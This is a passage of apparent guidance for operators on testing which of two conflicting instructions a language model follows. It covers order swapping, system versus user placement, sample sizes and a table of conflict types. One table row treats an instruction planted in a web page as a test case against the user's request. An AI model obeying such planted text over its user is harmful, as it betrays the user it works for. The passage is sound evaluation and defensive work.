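1. **Write at least 50 scenarios.** Each needs two conflicting instructions. Run each instruction alone first, because a model that can't follow it without opposition will also fail in a conflict.
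2. **Use both orders, and swap the contents.** Let the operator ask for camelCase in half of the trials and snake_case in the other half, so that a preference for one style doesn't look like obedience.
3. **Test one message and several.** Put the two instructions in the same message and then in separate messages. Try the task both before and after them.
4. **Separate role from label.** Send the operator's rule in the real system or developer message, and send the same labeled text in a user message. Put each before and after the competing instruction where the chat format allows it.
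5. **Collect several replies and score them with code where possible.** Report the share of all usable replies as well as decided ones, and list questions, refusals and mixed answers separately.

In step 4, testing 50 scenarios with two assignments of content and four layouts, and collecting three replies to each combination, produces 1,200 replies, or 300 per layout. If replies to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for each layout is about 11 percentage points either way. With 300 replies per layout from only ten scenarios, the margin would be about 22 points, so writing more scenarios is better than collecting more replies to each.

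Operators should test several kinds of conflict, because a model that simply favors instructions in one position can pass some of these tests but not all.

| Conflict | Correct result | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rule against a user's request | The operator's rule wins in both orders | A strong preference for either position |
| A user's request against the same user's later correction | The later message wins | A preference for early text |
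| A user's request against an instruction in a web page | The user's request wins in both orders | A strong preference for either position |
| Two of the operator's own lines in one message | Depends on what the operator meant | The operator should rewrite the lines |

For conflicts with one correct answer, the operator should judge a layout it plans to use by the test result for that layout. If outsiders can influence the order, the worst result across orders matters more than the average. The operator should also repeat the test after changing the model, the chat format or any reminder, since each can change which instruction the model follows.
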